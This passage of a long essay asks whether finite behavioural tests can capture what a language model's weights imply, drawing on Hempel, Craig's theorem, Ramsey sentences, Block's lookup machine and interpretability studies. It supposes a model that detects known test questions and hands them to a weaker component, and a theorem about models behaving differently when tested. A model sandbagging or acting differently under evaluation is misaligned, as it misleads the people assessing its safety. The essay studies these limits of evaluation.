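# Whether behavioural evaluations can capture the observable implications of a model's internal structure

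## What a model's internal structure implies and what a test can observe

A behavioural evaluation tests an AI model by giving it questions or tasks and scoring its responses, without examining the computation that produces them. Developers, regulators and outside auditors rely on these tests to judge what a model can do and whether people can use it safely. The results cover only the inputs that testers tried, but the model's weights, the numbers set by training, determine how it would respond to every input. Researchers disagree about whether a finite set of behavioural tests can capture everything observable that follows from the weights.

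The dispute resembles an older one in the philosophy of science. Scientists infer things they cannot see, such as electrons, from consequences they can see, and philosophers have long asked how much of a theory those consequences can establish. A similar question applies to a model's internal structure, meaning its weights and the computations they carry out between input and output. A claim about that structure has observable implications, which are consequences that an observation could confirm or refute. A model's owner can inspect its weights directly, unlike electrons, but it is hard to work out from billions of numbers what the model will do.

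### From weights to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) set out the arithmetic of a single step in *The Token Not Taken*. The model passes the tokens so far through its layers, which produce a row of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each token. The activations change with every input, but the model's weights do not.

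To choose the next token, the model uses the activations at the last position, a list of numbers *h*. For each token *i* in the vocabulary the weights include a list *w*ᵢ of the same length and a constant *b*ᵢ, and the model computes a score:

*z*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ

The score is high when *h* lines up well with *w*ᵢ. A function called softmax then turns the scores for all *K* tokens into probabilities that add up to one:

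*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ))

Hydari and Iqbal describe a toy customer-service model with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. The model gives these tokens scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which are converted to probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A separate program, the decoder, either takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text, and the model then scores the options for the next one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the text before it. The weights and the decoder's settings therefore determine the probability of every possible output for every prompt.

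The randomness in a language model's output comes from sampling. With the weights, input tokens and numerical conditions held fixed, the model computes the same probabilities each time. Commercial services add some variation, for instance when they process requests in batches, and a model that uses live data may never see the same input twice. Behaviour here means a model's outputs for given inputs, or the probabilities of those outputs. A tester who sees only the text has to estimate those probabilities by repeating the test. The toy model would deny the request about once in fifty draws, so one or two runs would usually miss the denial.

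### What an evaluation suite does

An evaluation suite is a finite collection of behavioural evaluations with a rule for scoring them, such as a benchmark of exam questions or a set of attempts to provoke harmful answers. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formally describes a suite as a protocol that allows a finite set of exchanges between tester and model and bases its verdict on those exchanges alone. Two hypotheses about a model are equivalent under the protocol if they give the same probability to every set of results the protocol could produce. No scoring rule can then tell them apart, though they may predict different behaviour on inputs outside the protocol. Santos-Grueiro still sees a use for suites, which find concrete failures and establish limits on a model's behaviour within the range they cover.

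That range is a small part of all possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, different prompts of exactly 20 tokens, which is roughly one sentence. A machine that tested a billion prompts a second for a billion years would try about 3 × 10^25 of them. Most of the 10^100 are gibberish that no user would type, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test, and current models accept prompts thousands of times longer.

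The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. He allowed an exception for functions with a finite set of inputs, because a tester can run them all. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, also covers this exception. A language model with a limit on prompt length meets the condition in principle. In practice, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that there are so many inputs that evaluators have to rely on rules of thumb about which ones matter.

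Casper and colleagues also sort tests by what the tester can access. Black-box access lets the tester send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets the tester see everything, including weights and activations, and train the model further. Grey-box access falls in between, such as when the tester can also see token probabilities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing, compares black-box access to being able to crash-test a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every component as well. A tester with the weights can also run every black-box test, so white-box access is strictly stronger than black-box access.

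### Reading and changing what happens inside

Interpretability is the study of how models produce their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains why the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, suits this work. Each layer adds its result to a running total that all later layers can use, so a researcher can examine the total after any layer.

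Researchers often read activations with a probe, a small classifier that learns to detect a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from the activations alone. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by switching a component off (ablation), copying activations from one input into the computation for another (patching), or adding a chosen vector to the activations to push the output in some direction (steering). With enough of these experiments, they may identify a circuit, a subset of the model's components that together carry out a particular computation.

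In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) changed activations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The researchers found activations that represented Texas at an intermediate step. When they replaced these with the activations for California, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

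Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying. A test suite that scored both replies would have found a correct sum and a sensible explanation, even though the explanation did not match the computation. The researchers report that their tracing methods gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they treat the results as hypotheses to check by intervention.

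### Four kinds of observable implication

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, say that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, so that a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove them wrong. The implications of a claim about internal structure fall into four kinds, depending on what a tester has to observe to check them.

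Some implications concern the output on a single prompt. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a very small network to add five-digit numbers. They worked out that it computed a digit in the middle of the answer from only three neighbouring columns, so it should fail when a carry has to travel further, as in 445 + 555, where a 1 from the last column carries all the way to the front. When they tested such sums, the network got them wrong. Anyone could have run the same sums without knowing the mechanism, but knowing it showed them which ones to try.

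Other implications concern a whole population of prompts. Some are universal claims, such as "the model never gives a wrong sum", which a single counterexample refutes but testing alone can establish only by covering every case. Others are claims about frequency, such as "the model gets 98% of such questions right", which evaluators can estimate from a sample. Evaluators often fail to distinguish the sample from the population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on all the similar questions the benchmark might have contained. The second figure is more uncertain because chance also affects which questions the benchmark includes. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary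 of the work, two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

A model's internal structure also implies what the model would do if somebody changed its weights or activations. The switch from Austin to Sacramento is one example. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) tested a more precise implication on larger networks that add numbers. If certain activations hold the carry, then swapping in activations with the opposite carry should change the one digit that depends on it, and swaps that leave the carry the same should change nothing. Both predictions were correct.

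Finally, a claim about structure can imply something about the activations. Quirke and colleagues proposed that their networks sort each pair of digits into three classes: pairs that add up to 10 or more, which always produce a carry; pairs that add up to 8 or less, which never do; and pairs that add up to 9, which produce a carry only if the column to the right does. The outputs of the relevant components should then form three separate groups, and a plot showed that they did.

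An ordinary behavioural test suite can test implications about single prompts directly and implications about populations of prompts by sampling. Testing implications about the effects of altering the model, or about its activations, would require the tester to alter the model or record its activations, which an ordinary suite does not involve.

### An adding network with one fault

Suppose a network adds two six-digit numbers, each from 000,000 to 999,999, and gives the right sum for every pair except those whose first number is 777,777. Each number can take a million values, so there are 10^12 possible pairs. The network gets a million of them wrong, or one pair in a million.

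| Kind of implication | Example in the faulty network | What the observer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Output on one prompt | 777,777 + 5 gives a wrong sum | Send that pair |
| Claim about a population | One pair in a million gives a wrong sum | Sample pairs at random, or run all 10^12 |
| Result of a change inside | Disabling the part that detects 777,777 corrects the sums | Alter activations or weights |
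| Pattern in the activations | Some activation takes an unusual value whenever the first number is 777,777 | Record activations |

The last two rows assume that the network has a distinct part for recognising 777,777. Another network could give the same answers, including the mistakes, but spread its handling of the exception over many components. The two rows would be false of that network.

Faults this rare do occur. An early subtraction network that Quirke and colleagues trained answered −000000 instead of +000000 whenever the two numbers were identical, which happens in one in a million six-digit questions. In response, they raised the share of such questions in the training data to 0.6%. They tested each finished network on a million questions and counted fewer than ten errors as better than 99.999% accuracy. The network with the 777,777 fault would almost certainly pass that test, even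 though a million random pairs would more likely than not include one it gets wrong.

### Three readings of the question

Whether behavioural tests can capture the observable implications of a model's structure could be any of three questions, and people who seem to disagree have sometimes answered different ones.

The question may be whether, for each implication, there is a test that could check it. For implications about outputs, there is. If the adding network gets 777,777 + 5 wrong, giving it that sum will reveal the error. Implications about activations, or about the effects of changing them, can also be tested, but only with white-box access. Whether behavioural tests can check every implication therefore depends on whether one counts these.

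The question may instead be whether one finite suite could check all the implications. The previous answer does not settle this, because a suite has to include the right test before anyone knows which test that is. A complete suite is feasible for the adding network, since testing all 10^12 pairs at a million a second takes less than twelve days. For a language model with 10^100 short prompts, a complete suite can be defined but not run. Even a complete suite could not distinguish a network that adds column by column from one that looks up every sum in an enormous stored table, if both were right on every pair. The two would be observationally equivalent, meaning that they give the same results on every observation in a stated class, here all inputs and outputs. Patching the activations could still tell them apart.

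On the remaining reading, the question is whether a finite test suite can justify confidence about the inputs it leaves out. All science reasons from examined cases to unexamined ones, and the strength of the inference depends on what else one knows, including how the tester chose the inputs, how the network was produced, and whether the model behaves the same way when it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a tester runs a thousand pairs of numbers through an adding network and every sum is right. A million conceivable networks have a fault like the one at 777,777, one for each possible first number, and a thousand pairs can rule out at most a thousand of them. At least 999,000 still fit the results. The tester may well be right to think them all far-fetched, but the reason must come from something other than the thousand sums.

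## The view that behavioural tests can reach every observable implication

An argument from the philosophy of science casts doubt on the idea that knowing the adding network's internal structure could provide the reason that a thousand correct sums cannot give. The argument is that if a claim about hidden structure has observable consequences, a list of those consequences could replace the claim, and mentioning the structure would add nothing testable.

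### The theoretician's dilemma

Carl Hempel's *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958) gave the argument its standard form. Hempel divided the vocabulary of a science into observational and theoretical terms. People can tell by direct observation whether an observational term, such as "floats", applies to something. Theoretical terms, such as "electron" or "magnetic field", stand for things that nobody can observe directly.

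In Hempel's simplest example, the generalisation "Wood floats on water and iron sinks in it" uses only observational terms, but it has exceptions, because some kinds of wood sink and a hollow iron ball can float. Under a better law, a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity, which is its weight divided by its volume, is lower than the liquid's. Hempel treats specific gravity as a theoretical term for the sake of the illustration. The term improves the prediction, but the same law can be stated using only weight and volume.

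Psychologists of the time disagreed about whether all theoretical terms were like this. Some explained behaviour by unobservable states, such as drives and habits, that linked an animal's experience to what it did next. Clark Hull asked why anyone should "use several equations where one would do", though he had reasons for keeping these states. B. F. Skinner argued that if the experience reliably produces the state and the state reliably produces the response, then a law must connect the experience to the response, and psychologists may as well study that law.

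Hempel turned this into a dilemma. If a theory's terms do not connect observations, they are unnecessary to science. If they do, a law that connects the observations directly could replace them, so they are still unnecessary.

The claim about replacement has a short proof. Suppose a theory allows scientists to deduce one observation, O₂, from another, O₁. The theory then implies the sentence "if O₁, then O₂", which contains only observational terms, and anyone who has that sentence can make the deduction without the theory. The set of all the observational sentences that the theory implies therefore supports every deduction of one observation from another that the theory supports. It supports no others, since every sentence in it follows from the theory.

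### Craig's theorem

This set is usually infinite, so it can't be written out in full. A usable theory has axioms, and there must be a mechanical way to tell whether a given sentence is one of them, or nobody could check a proof. In 1953 the logician William Craig proved that, under very weak conditions, the observational part of a theory has axioms of this kind. Ketland's *Craig's Theorem* gives a compact proof in three steps.

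The first step is to list the observational theorems. We go through all possible strings of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each one is a valid proof from the theory's axioms. If a valid proof's last line contains only observational terms, we add that line to the list. Every observational theorem has a proof of finite length, so it will eventually appear on the list. We call the entries S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on.

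The list itself cannot serve as a set of axioms. We can confirm that a sentence is on it by waiting for the sentence to appear, but a sentence that has not appeared after a million entries might still appear later. A short sentence can have a very long proof, so we cannot use a sentence's length to decide when to stop waiting.

The next step is to replace the *n*th sentence in the list with *n* copies of itself, joined by "and". S₁ stays as it is, S₂ becomes "S₂ and S₂", and S₃ becomes "S₃ and S₃ and S₃". Repeating a sentence adds nothing to its content, so each new sentence is logically equivalent to the one it replaces, and the new list has the same consequences as the old one.

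The last step is to show that membership of the new list is decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure always ends with a yes or a no. Suppose the third entry was "ice floats on water". Its replacement is "ice floats on water and ice floats on water and ice floats on water", which has 14 words. A 14-word sentence cannot contain more than 14 copies of anything, so if it is on the new list, it is among the first 14 entries. The procedure generates those entries and checks whether the sentence is one of them. The same method works for a sentence of any length, and the list never runs out, because it includes logical truths such as "if ice floats, ice floats". The new list is therefore a proper set of axioms for everything observable that the theory implies, and it contains no theoretical terms.

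The theorem requires a mechanical way to recognise the theory's axioms, its valid proofs and its observational terms. Hempel thought any scientific theory could meet these conditions, provided that definite rules connect its theoretical terms to observations. Some scientists held that these rules are always a little vague, and Hempel later worried that predictions depend on provisos, such as the absence of outside interference.

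The theorem does not depend on where the line between the two vocabularies falls. Lutz (2024) points out in *On Hempel on Hempel* that Hempel's analysis needs only a basic vocabulary that people already understand, whether or not it is observational.

### The Ramsey sentence

The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey had found another way to remove theoretical terms in an essay published in 1931. His method keeps the theory whole but replaces each theoretical term with "some property or other".

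Hempel illustrates it with a deliberately oversimplified theory of white phosphorus. The theory has two theoretical terms, "is white phosphorus" and "has an ignition temperature of 30°C", and it makes these claims:

- White phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and burns the skin.
- White phosphorus has an ignition temperature of 30°C.
- Anything with an ignition temperature of 30°C bursts into flame in air that a thermometer shows to be warmer than that.

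The Ramsey sentence puts variables, φ and ψ, in place of the two terms. It states that there are two properties, φ and ψ, such that anything with φ has the smell, the three solubilities and the effect on skin, anything with φ also has ψ, and anything with ψ bursts into flame in air above 30°C. With G for the garlic smell, T, V and E for the solubilities, S for the skin burns and F for catching fire, the sentence is:

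∃φ ∃ψ ∀x [(φx → Gx ∧ Tx ∧ Vx ∧ Ex ∧ Sx) ∧ (φx → ψx) ∧ (ψx → Fx)]

The words "white phosphorus" have gone, but Hempel notes that the sentence has exactly the same observational consequences as the original theory.

Philosophers disagree about how much this removes. Hempel thought that it avoided hypothetical entities only in its wording, because the sentence still asserts that something plays the part of phosphorus. He also called it perhaps the most satisfactory way to understand what a theory asserts. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, built on Ramsey's idea to define theoretical terms. He preferred to call the result a vindication of those terms, because people who can define them have no good reason to want to do without them.

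### A table in place of the weights

Hempel and Craig's argument about scientific theories extends to a language model. The theory is the model's weights, together with the arithmetic that turns a prompt into probabilities. The observation sentences are statements such as "after this prompt, the next token is 'Austin' with probability 0.8". The Craig-style replacement for the weights is then a table with a row for every prompt the model accepts and a column for every possible next token.

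The table also covers longer answers, since their probabilities are products of entries in different rows. Claims about a population of prompts follow from adding up rows. The table therefore contains everything the weights imply about the model's text.

A model is in some ways an easier case than a theory in physics. Craig repeated his sentences because nobody could otherwise tell whether a sentence belonged on the list, whereas one run of the model, under fixed numerical conditions, shows whether a row of the table is correct. The model's arithmetic also connects weights to outputs exactly, without vague rules. If prompts have a maximum length, the table is finite.

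The best argument for the behavioural view compares any two claims about a model's internals. If the claims imply different output probabilities for some prompt, a tester can send that prompt, although a small difference may take many repetitions to detect. If they imply the same probabilities for every prompt, people who use the model as it stands will never encounter a difference, whichever claim is true. On this view, behavioural tests can settle any dispute about internals that has a bearing on what the model does to anyone.

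Hempel gives another reason to be suspicious of hidden structure. His example starts with L, a set of well-established findings about how animals learn, and P, any theory at all, such as the axioms of an unusual geometry. Adding the rule "if P, then L" to P gives a theory that implies all the findings, although geometry has nothing to do with learning. Hempel argued that a good theory needs more than the right consequences. Similarly, someone who sees a language model flatter its users and attributes to it a hidden goal of pleasing them has added nothing testable unless the goal also implies something about prompts that nobody has tried.

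The argument covers only the outputs of the unmodified model. Craig's theorem allows any division between observation and theory, so a researcher who records activations can count statements about them as observations. The replacement table then needs columns for activations, which a tester who sees only text cannot fill in. A model with altered weights needs a separate table.

### What a probe cannot tell apart

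Few researchers who put behaviour first go this far. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take a more moderate view of attempts to find out whether language models have beliefs, desires or intentions by looking for internal states that play those roles. They argue that varied observation of behaviour has to come first and that research on internals, though they do not dismiss it, cannot be the largest part of the answer.

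Research on belief often relies on probes that learn to tell true sentences, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", from false ones, such as "Russia is smaller than Hungary". If a probe also works on new sentences, the researcher may conclude that the model represents truth, which would be a step towards showing that it has beliefs. Some early probes failed this test, including one kind that was trained on affirmative statements and stopped working on negated ones. Later work found patterns that generalise better, including a pair of directions in the activations. One tracks truth in general, and the other depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negative.

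Friedman and Duede have a different worry, which would remain even if the probes worked well. People can act on a claim without believing it, a state the philosopher Michael Bratman called acceptance. A lawyer may treat a client's story as true throughout a trial while privately doubting it. Like belief, acceptance guides what people do and appears across many subjects, and people try to keep the things they accept consistent. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, while what people accept depends on the practical stakes. To tell them apart, an observer has to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see what changes.

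A probe trained on sentences labelled true or false can't detect this difference, because the stakes don't vary in its training data. It may also have learned to detect a different property that usually accompanies truth, such as being widely believed by experts. Results can also depend heavily on which concepts the researcher chooses to probe for. In a network trained to play the board game Othello, probes for "black" and "white" squares gave very different results from probes for "mine" and "yours".

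To vary the stakes in a behavioural test, a researcher could ask a model about a drug dose in a quiz, then ask again on behalf of someone about to take the drug. The researcher could then supply new evidence. An answer that changed with the evidence but not with the stakes would look more like belief than acceptance. This does not rule out using probes, since a researcher could record activations during the same three conversations and train a probe on them. Friedman and Duede say that designing such a dataset would be a research task in itself, and the design would have to start from how belief and acceptance differ in behaviour. This supports their claim that behaviour should come first, but it leaves open whether the activations would reveal something that the answers did not.

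Proponents of this view have a precedent in neuroscience, where observing behaviour showed researchers which internal mechanism to look for. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field that they generate, and they adjust their signals when another fish comes near. Researchers first studied this adjustment by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals correspond mainly to communication, while prey affect a small area. They then used localised signals and found a filtering mechanism in the fish's nervous system that the earlier experiments had missed.

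For language models, Friedman and Duede propose varying the conversation. Testers can change the prompts, the model's tools, the earlier text in its context, its standing instructions or its training. Changing the training goes beyond behavioural evaluation in the strict sense, since it alters the model. In one experiment they describe, researchers asked models for their opinions, for instance on whether to ban single-use plastics, and then observed a related choice, such as whether the model picked disposable or reusable utensils. After the models had read documents or debated the subject, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted significantly. The researchers could report this without settling whether the models had beliefs.

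Hempel's essay covers some difficulties with this way of measuring belief. The psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues proposed that a rat expects food at a certain place if, when it is trained, hungry and blocked from its usual path, it chooses the path that points straight to that place. If this definition is read as an ordinary "if" statement, every untested rat satisfies it, and so counts as expecting food there. The philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap avoided the problem by applying the term only to cases under test, which leaves it undefined for untested cases.

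Hempel adds that when a term has two tests, its definition contains a factual claim, because anything that passes one test must also pass the other. Similarly, anyone who treats opinions and utensils as tests of a single belief would be predicting that the two agree, and an experiment can show that they do not. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model's stated opinion may not be a real belief and that its actions may differ from its beliefs.

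Friedman and Duede also want the tests to be severe in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense, meaning that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail the test if it were false. They apply this standard one context at a time, and accept that a result in one context may not hold in another. They regard this slow progress as a merit. But it is a large concession for anyone who hopes that behavioural tests can reach every implication, because a model's weights also determine what it would do in all the contexts that nobody has tested.

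### The cost of doing without theory

Craig wrote that the axioms his method produces "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". They include every observational theorem in some form, so there are infinitely many of them even when a few would have been enough. A scientist can write them down only by deriving the consequences of the original theory. Ketland therefore calls the replacement parasitic on the original, and reports that the philosopher Hartry Field described it as "bizarre trickery" that explains nothing. Ketland also doubts whether a vocabulary divides cleanly into observational and theoretical terms. "Red" looks like an observational word, but red blood cells are too small to see. This problem is less serious for a language model, because output tokens are easy to distinguish from activations.

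The charge of parasitism also applies a little differently to models. A tester can fill in a row of the table by sending the prompt, without knowing any of the weights. But no one can fill in every row, and the weights that generate the rows are a much shorter description than the full table, at a few billion numbers or perhaps a few trillion.

Logicians have shown that infinite theories can often be given a short description too, if some vocabulary is added. Stephen Kleene proved a result of this kind in 1952, and Craig and Robert Vaught strengthened it in 1958. Pakhomov and Visser (2017) restate the conditions and give a proof in *On a Question of Krajewski's*. A procedure must be able to list the theory's theorems, and the theory must have no finite models, meaning that it could not be true of a world with finitely many things. Then, with at least one new predicate that relates two or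 more things, a finite set of axioms can imply everything in the original theory and no other statements in the original vocabulary.

Adding a predicate can let a few axioms replace an infinite list. For example, the theory "there are infinitely many things" needs infinitely many axioms if its only vocabulary is logic and identity: there are at least two things, at least three, and so on. If we add a relation, "comes before", three axioms are enough: nothing comes before itself; if *a* comes before *b* and *b* before *c*, then *a* comes before *c*; and everything comes before something. Only an infinite world can satisfy these axioms, and any infinite collection can be ordered in this way, so they imply nothing more about the number of things than the infinite list does.

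The general proof uses a more powerful device, which *Satisfaction relations for proper classes* (2012) summarises. The new predicates describe the theory's own language and what it means for a sentence in that language to be true, and an axiom then states that every sentence in the theory is true.

Each condition matters. New predicates that apply to only one thing at a time, such as "is heavy", may not be enough. The result also fails for some theories that have finite models, although Pakhomov and Visser extend it to theories with only finitely many finite models, and to any listable theory if the language has no identity sign. For someone who wants to dispense with theoretical terms, the result removes the complaint about infinitely many axioms, but only by adding predicates that are not observational terms.

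Theoretical terms also make a theory easier to extend. If "temperature" meant the reading on a mercury thermometer, nothing could have a temperature above the boiling point of mercury or below its freezing point. If it means a property that the thermometer partly indicates, scientists can add other thermometers and still measure the same property. Hempel did not think this proved the terms indispensable, since scientists could always change the definition, but he thought it helped them find new laws. Someone who defines a model's reasoning ability as its score on one benchmark must likewise choose whether to change the definition when a new benchmark appears.

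Hilary Putnam gave a more direct reply to Craig-style elimination in 1965. He denied its assumption that the only aim of science is successful prediction. Scientists use terms such as "virus" and "radio star" because they want to talk about viruses and radio stars. On this account, a list that predicted every symptom of every patient would still leave out what medical researchers were trying to learn. The reply also has force for language models. The complete table for the faulty adding network records every wrong sum, but not which components cause the errors, which an engineer needs to know to repair the network.

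An advocate of behavioural testing can accept all this and still hold that the table contains every prediction about outputs. Putnam's argument gives other reasons to study internals, but most safety evaluations are mainly about what the model will do.

### White phosphorus and the untested case

Hempel's answer to the dilemma concerns prediction. Suppose someone finds a substance that smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, and burns the skin. In Hempel's theory these are signs of white phosphorus, and each also occurs without the others in other substances. Finding all five together is therefore good evidence, though not proof, that the substance is white phosphorus. If it is, the theory implies that it will burst into flame in air above 30°C.

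The Craig-style replacement cannot support this prediction. The theory states that white phosphorus has the five signs, but not that everything with the five signs is white phosphorus, so the only observational sentences that can be deduced from it are logical truths. The replacement contains only those sentences. The Ramsey sentence cannot support the prediction either. If a property that nothing has counts as a property, φ and ψ could both be such properties, and the sentence would be true whatever happened to the garlic-smelling substance. Hempel concluded that the dilemma rests on a false premise, because theories support inductive inferences as well as deductions from one observation to another. In an inductive inference, the evidence makes a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it.

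Philosophers argued about this example for years, with Israel Scheffler, Keith Lehrer and Raimo Tuomela defending versions of Hempel's claim and Herbert Bohnert, Clifford Hooker, Wolfgang Stegmüller and James Cornman opposing it. Part of the difficulty is that inductive support does not pass from step to step as deduction does. Learning that a playing card is red makes it more likely to be the ace of hearts, but no more likely to be an ace. Hempel's inference from the signs to phosphorus and from phosphorus to fire therefore works only if the signs make phosphorus highly probable, not just more probable than before.

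Even then, a critic can revive the dilemma in terms of probability. Suppose a chemist is 90% sure that anything with the five signs is white phosphorus, which always catches fire in warm air, and thinks that other substances with the same signs would do so one time in ten. The probability of fire is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. The chemist can now say that things with these five signs catch fire in warm air with probability 0.91, without mentioning phosphorus. The same calculation works for any theory that assigns probabilities, so theoretical terms are as dispensable here as they were in deduction. But the chemist got the 0.91 from beliefs about phosphorus. Someone who had never seen a substance with all five signs near a flame, and had no theory of what the signs indicated, would have no reason to choose that number over any other.

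Later writers divide along similar lines. *Craig's Theorem and Scientific Instrumentalism* (1985), a Berkeley dissertation, rejects the objection about lost inductive power but argues that the replacement can lose the original theory's power to explain, under each of ten accounts of explanation. Raatikainen, in *Ramsification and Inductive Inference*, revives Hempel's point and applies it to the Ramsey sentence, which may destroy the inductive connections between theory and observation. The wider programme has few defenders. According to Psillos (2022), in *Re-inflating the Realism-Instrumentalism Controversy*, philosophers of the 1960s almost summarily dismissed the form of instrumentalism that relied on Craig's theorem, though other forms survive. Instrumentalism is the view that theories are nothing but tools for prediction.

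For a language model, the dispute depends on how much of the table of inputs and outputs the tester has. A tester with every row could predict any output without a theory of the internals, so the behavioural view would be right about outputs. An actual evaluator has a few thousand or a few million rows and wants to predict the rest. A complete table for the small network that Quirke and Barez studied would include its failure on 445 + 555, but their account of the mechanism gave them a reason to expect that failure.

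## The view that some implications escape any finite set of tests

Critics of behavioural testing point out that many different mechanisms could have produced the outputs an evaluator has seen, and that some of them would respond quite differently to the next prompt.

### A machine that looks up its replies

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, contains the best-known illustration of this idea, which the computer scientist John McCarthy had mentioned in passing in 1956. Block was criticising the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

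Block first made the test harder to criticise by leaving out the judge, since judges can be gullible. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a 200-line program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and turning them into questions, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block considered the view that conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make.

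He then described a machine that has this capacity and, in his opinion, no intelligence. A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A team of programmers goes through them and keeps those in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by imagining how one particular person would answer. The machine stores these conversations. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator responds with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

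Block wrote that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and plays each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but his games are no evidence that he is good at chess.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block took an estimate of 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences and supposed that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour-long conversation has 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Others might add a condition to the definition of intelligence, such as that the machine must avoid searches that grow exponentially with the length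 of the conversation. Block answered that anyone who adds this condition has conceded his point, because the condition concerns how the machine works and not which replies it gives.

Block's example shows that two systems can behave equally well and work differently inside, but it doesn't support the critics of finite testing. His table covers every conversation of up to an hour, so the machine replies sensibly even in conversations nobody has tested, and there is no bad behaviour for a test to miss.

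Its size also rules it out as a description of a real language model. A trillion weights of 16 bits each hold 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which cannot store 10^1500 separately chosen replies, so a model that replies sensibly over that whole range must be computing its replies in some way that needs less storage. But a table of answers to one benchmark would fit easily, since a million answers of 1,000 bits each would take up less than a ten-thousandth of the space.

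### A small table and a hidden switch

Suppose a laboratory uses 500 questions to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Two imaginary models would mislead it in opposite directions. One is a table with 500 rows, which contains an expert answer to each question and nothing else. The laboratory would conclude that this model is dangerous, though the table could not answer any other question. The other model has real expertise, but it checks whether each prompt is one of the 500. If it is, a much weaker component writes the answer, and the laboratory would conclude that this model is harmless.

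Hardly anyone believes that current models work in either of these ways, but as with the thousand correct sums, the reason to reject these possibilities has to come from outside the test results, for instance from knowledge of how developers train models. Critics want evaluators to state these premises, because people with different premises can interpret the same result differently. If a model fails all 500 questions, one evaluator may infer that it lacks the knowledge and another that it is hiding the knowledge.

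The critics see the same problem in the possible reply that models are known to generalise well beyond their training data. If a model trained on one dataset does well on a second, that is evidence about its performance on the second, but a conclusion about a third requires a further premise.

The two models are not equally hard to expose, however. If the evaluator writes 500 new questions after the developer has fixed the weights, the table will fail them. The new questions will also expose a switch that depends on the exact wording of the old ones, since the model will now answer with its full expertise. A switch that responds to something all test questions share, such as their style, could still go undetected.

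### A theorem about passed suites

Santos-Grueiro turns the general idea into a theorem about alignment, meaning whether a model has the goals and constraints that its developers intended. The theorem uses the following notation:

- *h* is a history, a sequence of the tester's inputs and the model's responses: (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ).
- *H* is the set of all possible histories, and *H*ᴇ is the finite set of histories that an evaluation *E* can produce.
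- θ is a hypothesis about the model, such as a set of goals, that determines how it would respond after any history. Θ is the set of all the hypotheses under consideration.
- *z* is any information available to the model that is correlated with being tested, such as the format of the prompt.
- π(*a* | *h*, *z*, θ) is the probability that the model gives response *a* after history *h* when it receives signal *z*, if θ is true.

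The theorem has three assumptions. First, the evaluator sees behaviour only on *H*ᴇ. Second, the set Θ includes hypotheses under which the model's responses depend on *z*. Third, Θ contains two hypotheses, θ and θ′, that give the same probabilities for every history in *H*ᴇ but different probabilities for some histories outside it. Under these assumptions, no test based on *E* can distinguish θ from θ′.

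The proof calculates the probability of an arbitrary history in *H*ᴇ:

P(*h* | θ) = ∫ P(*z* | *E*) ∏ᵢ P(*o*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ₋₁) π(*a*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ₋₁, *o*ᵢ, *z*, θ) d*z*

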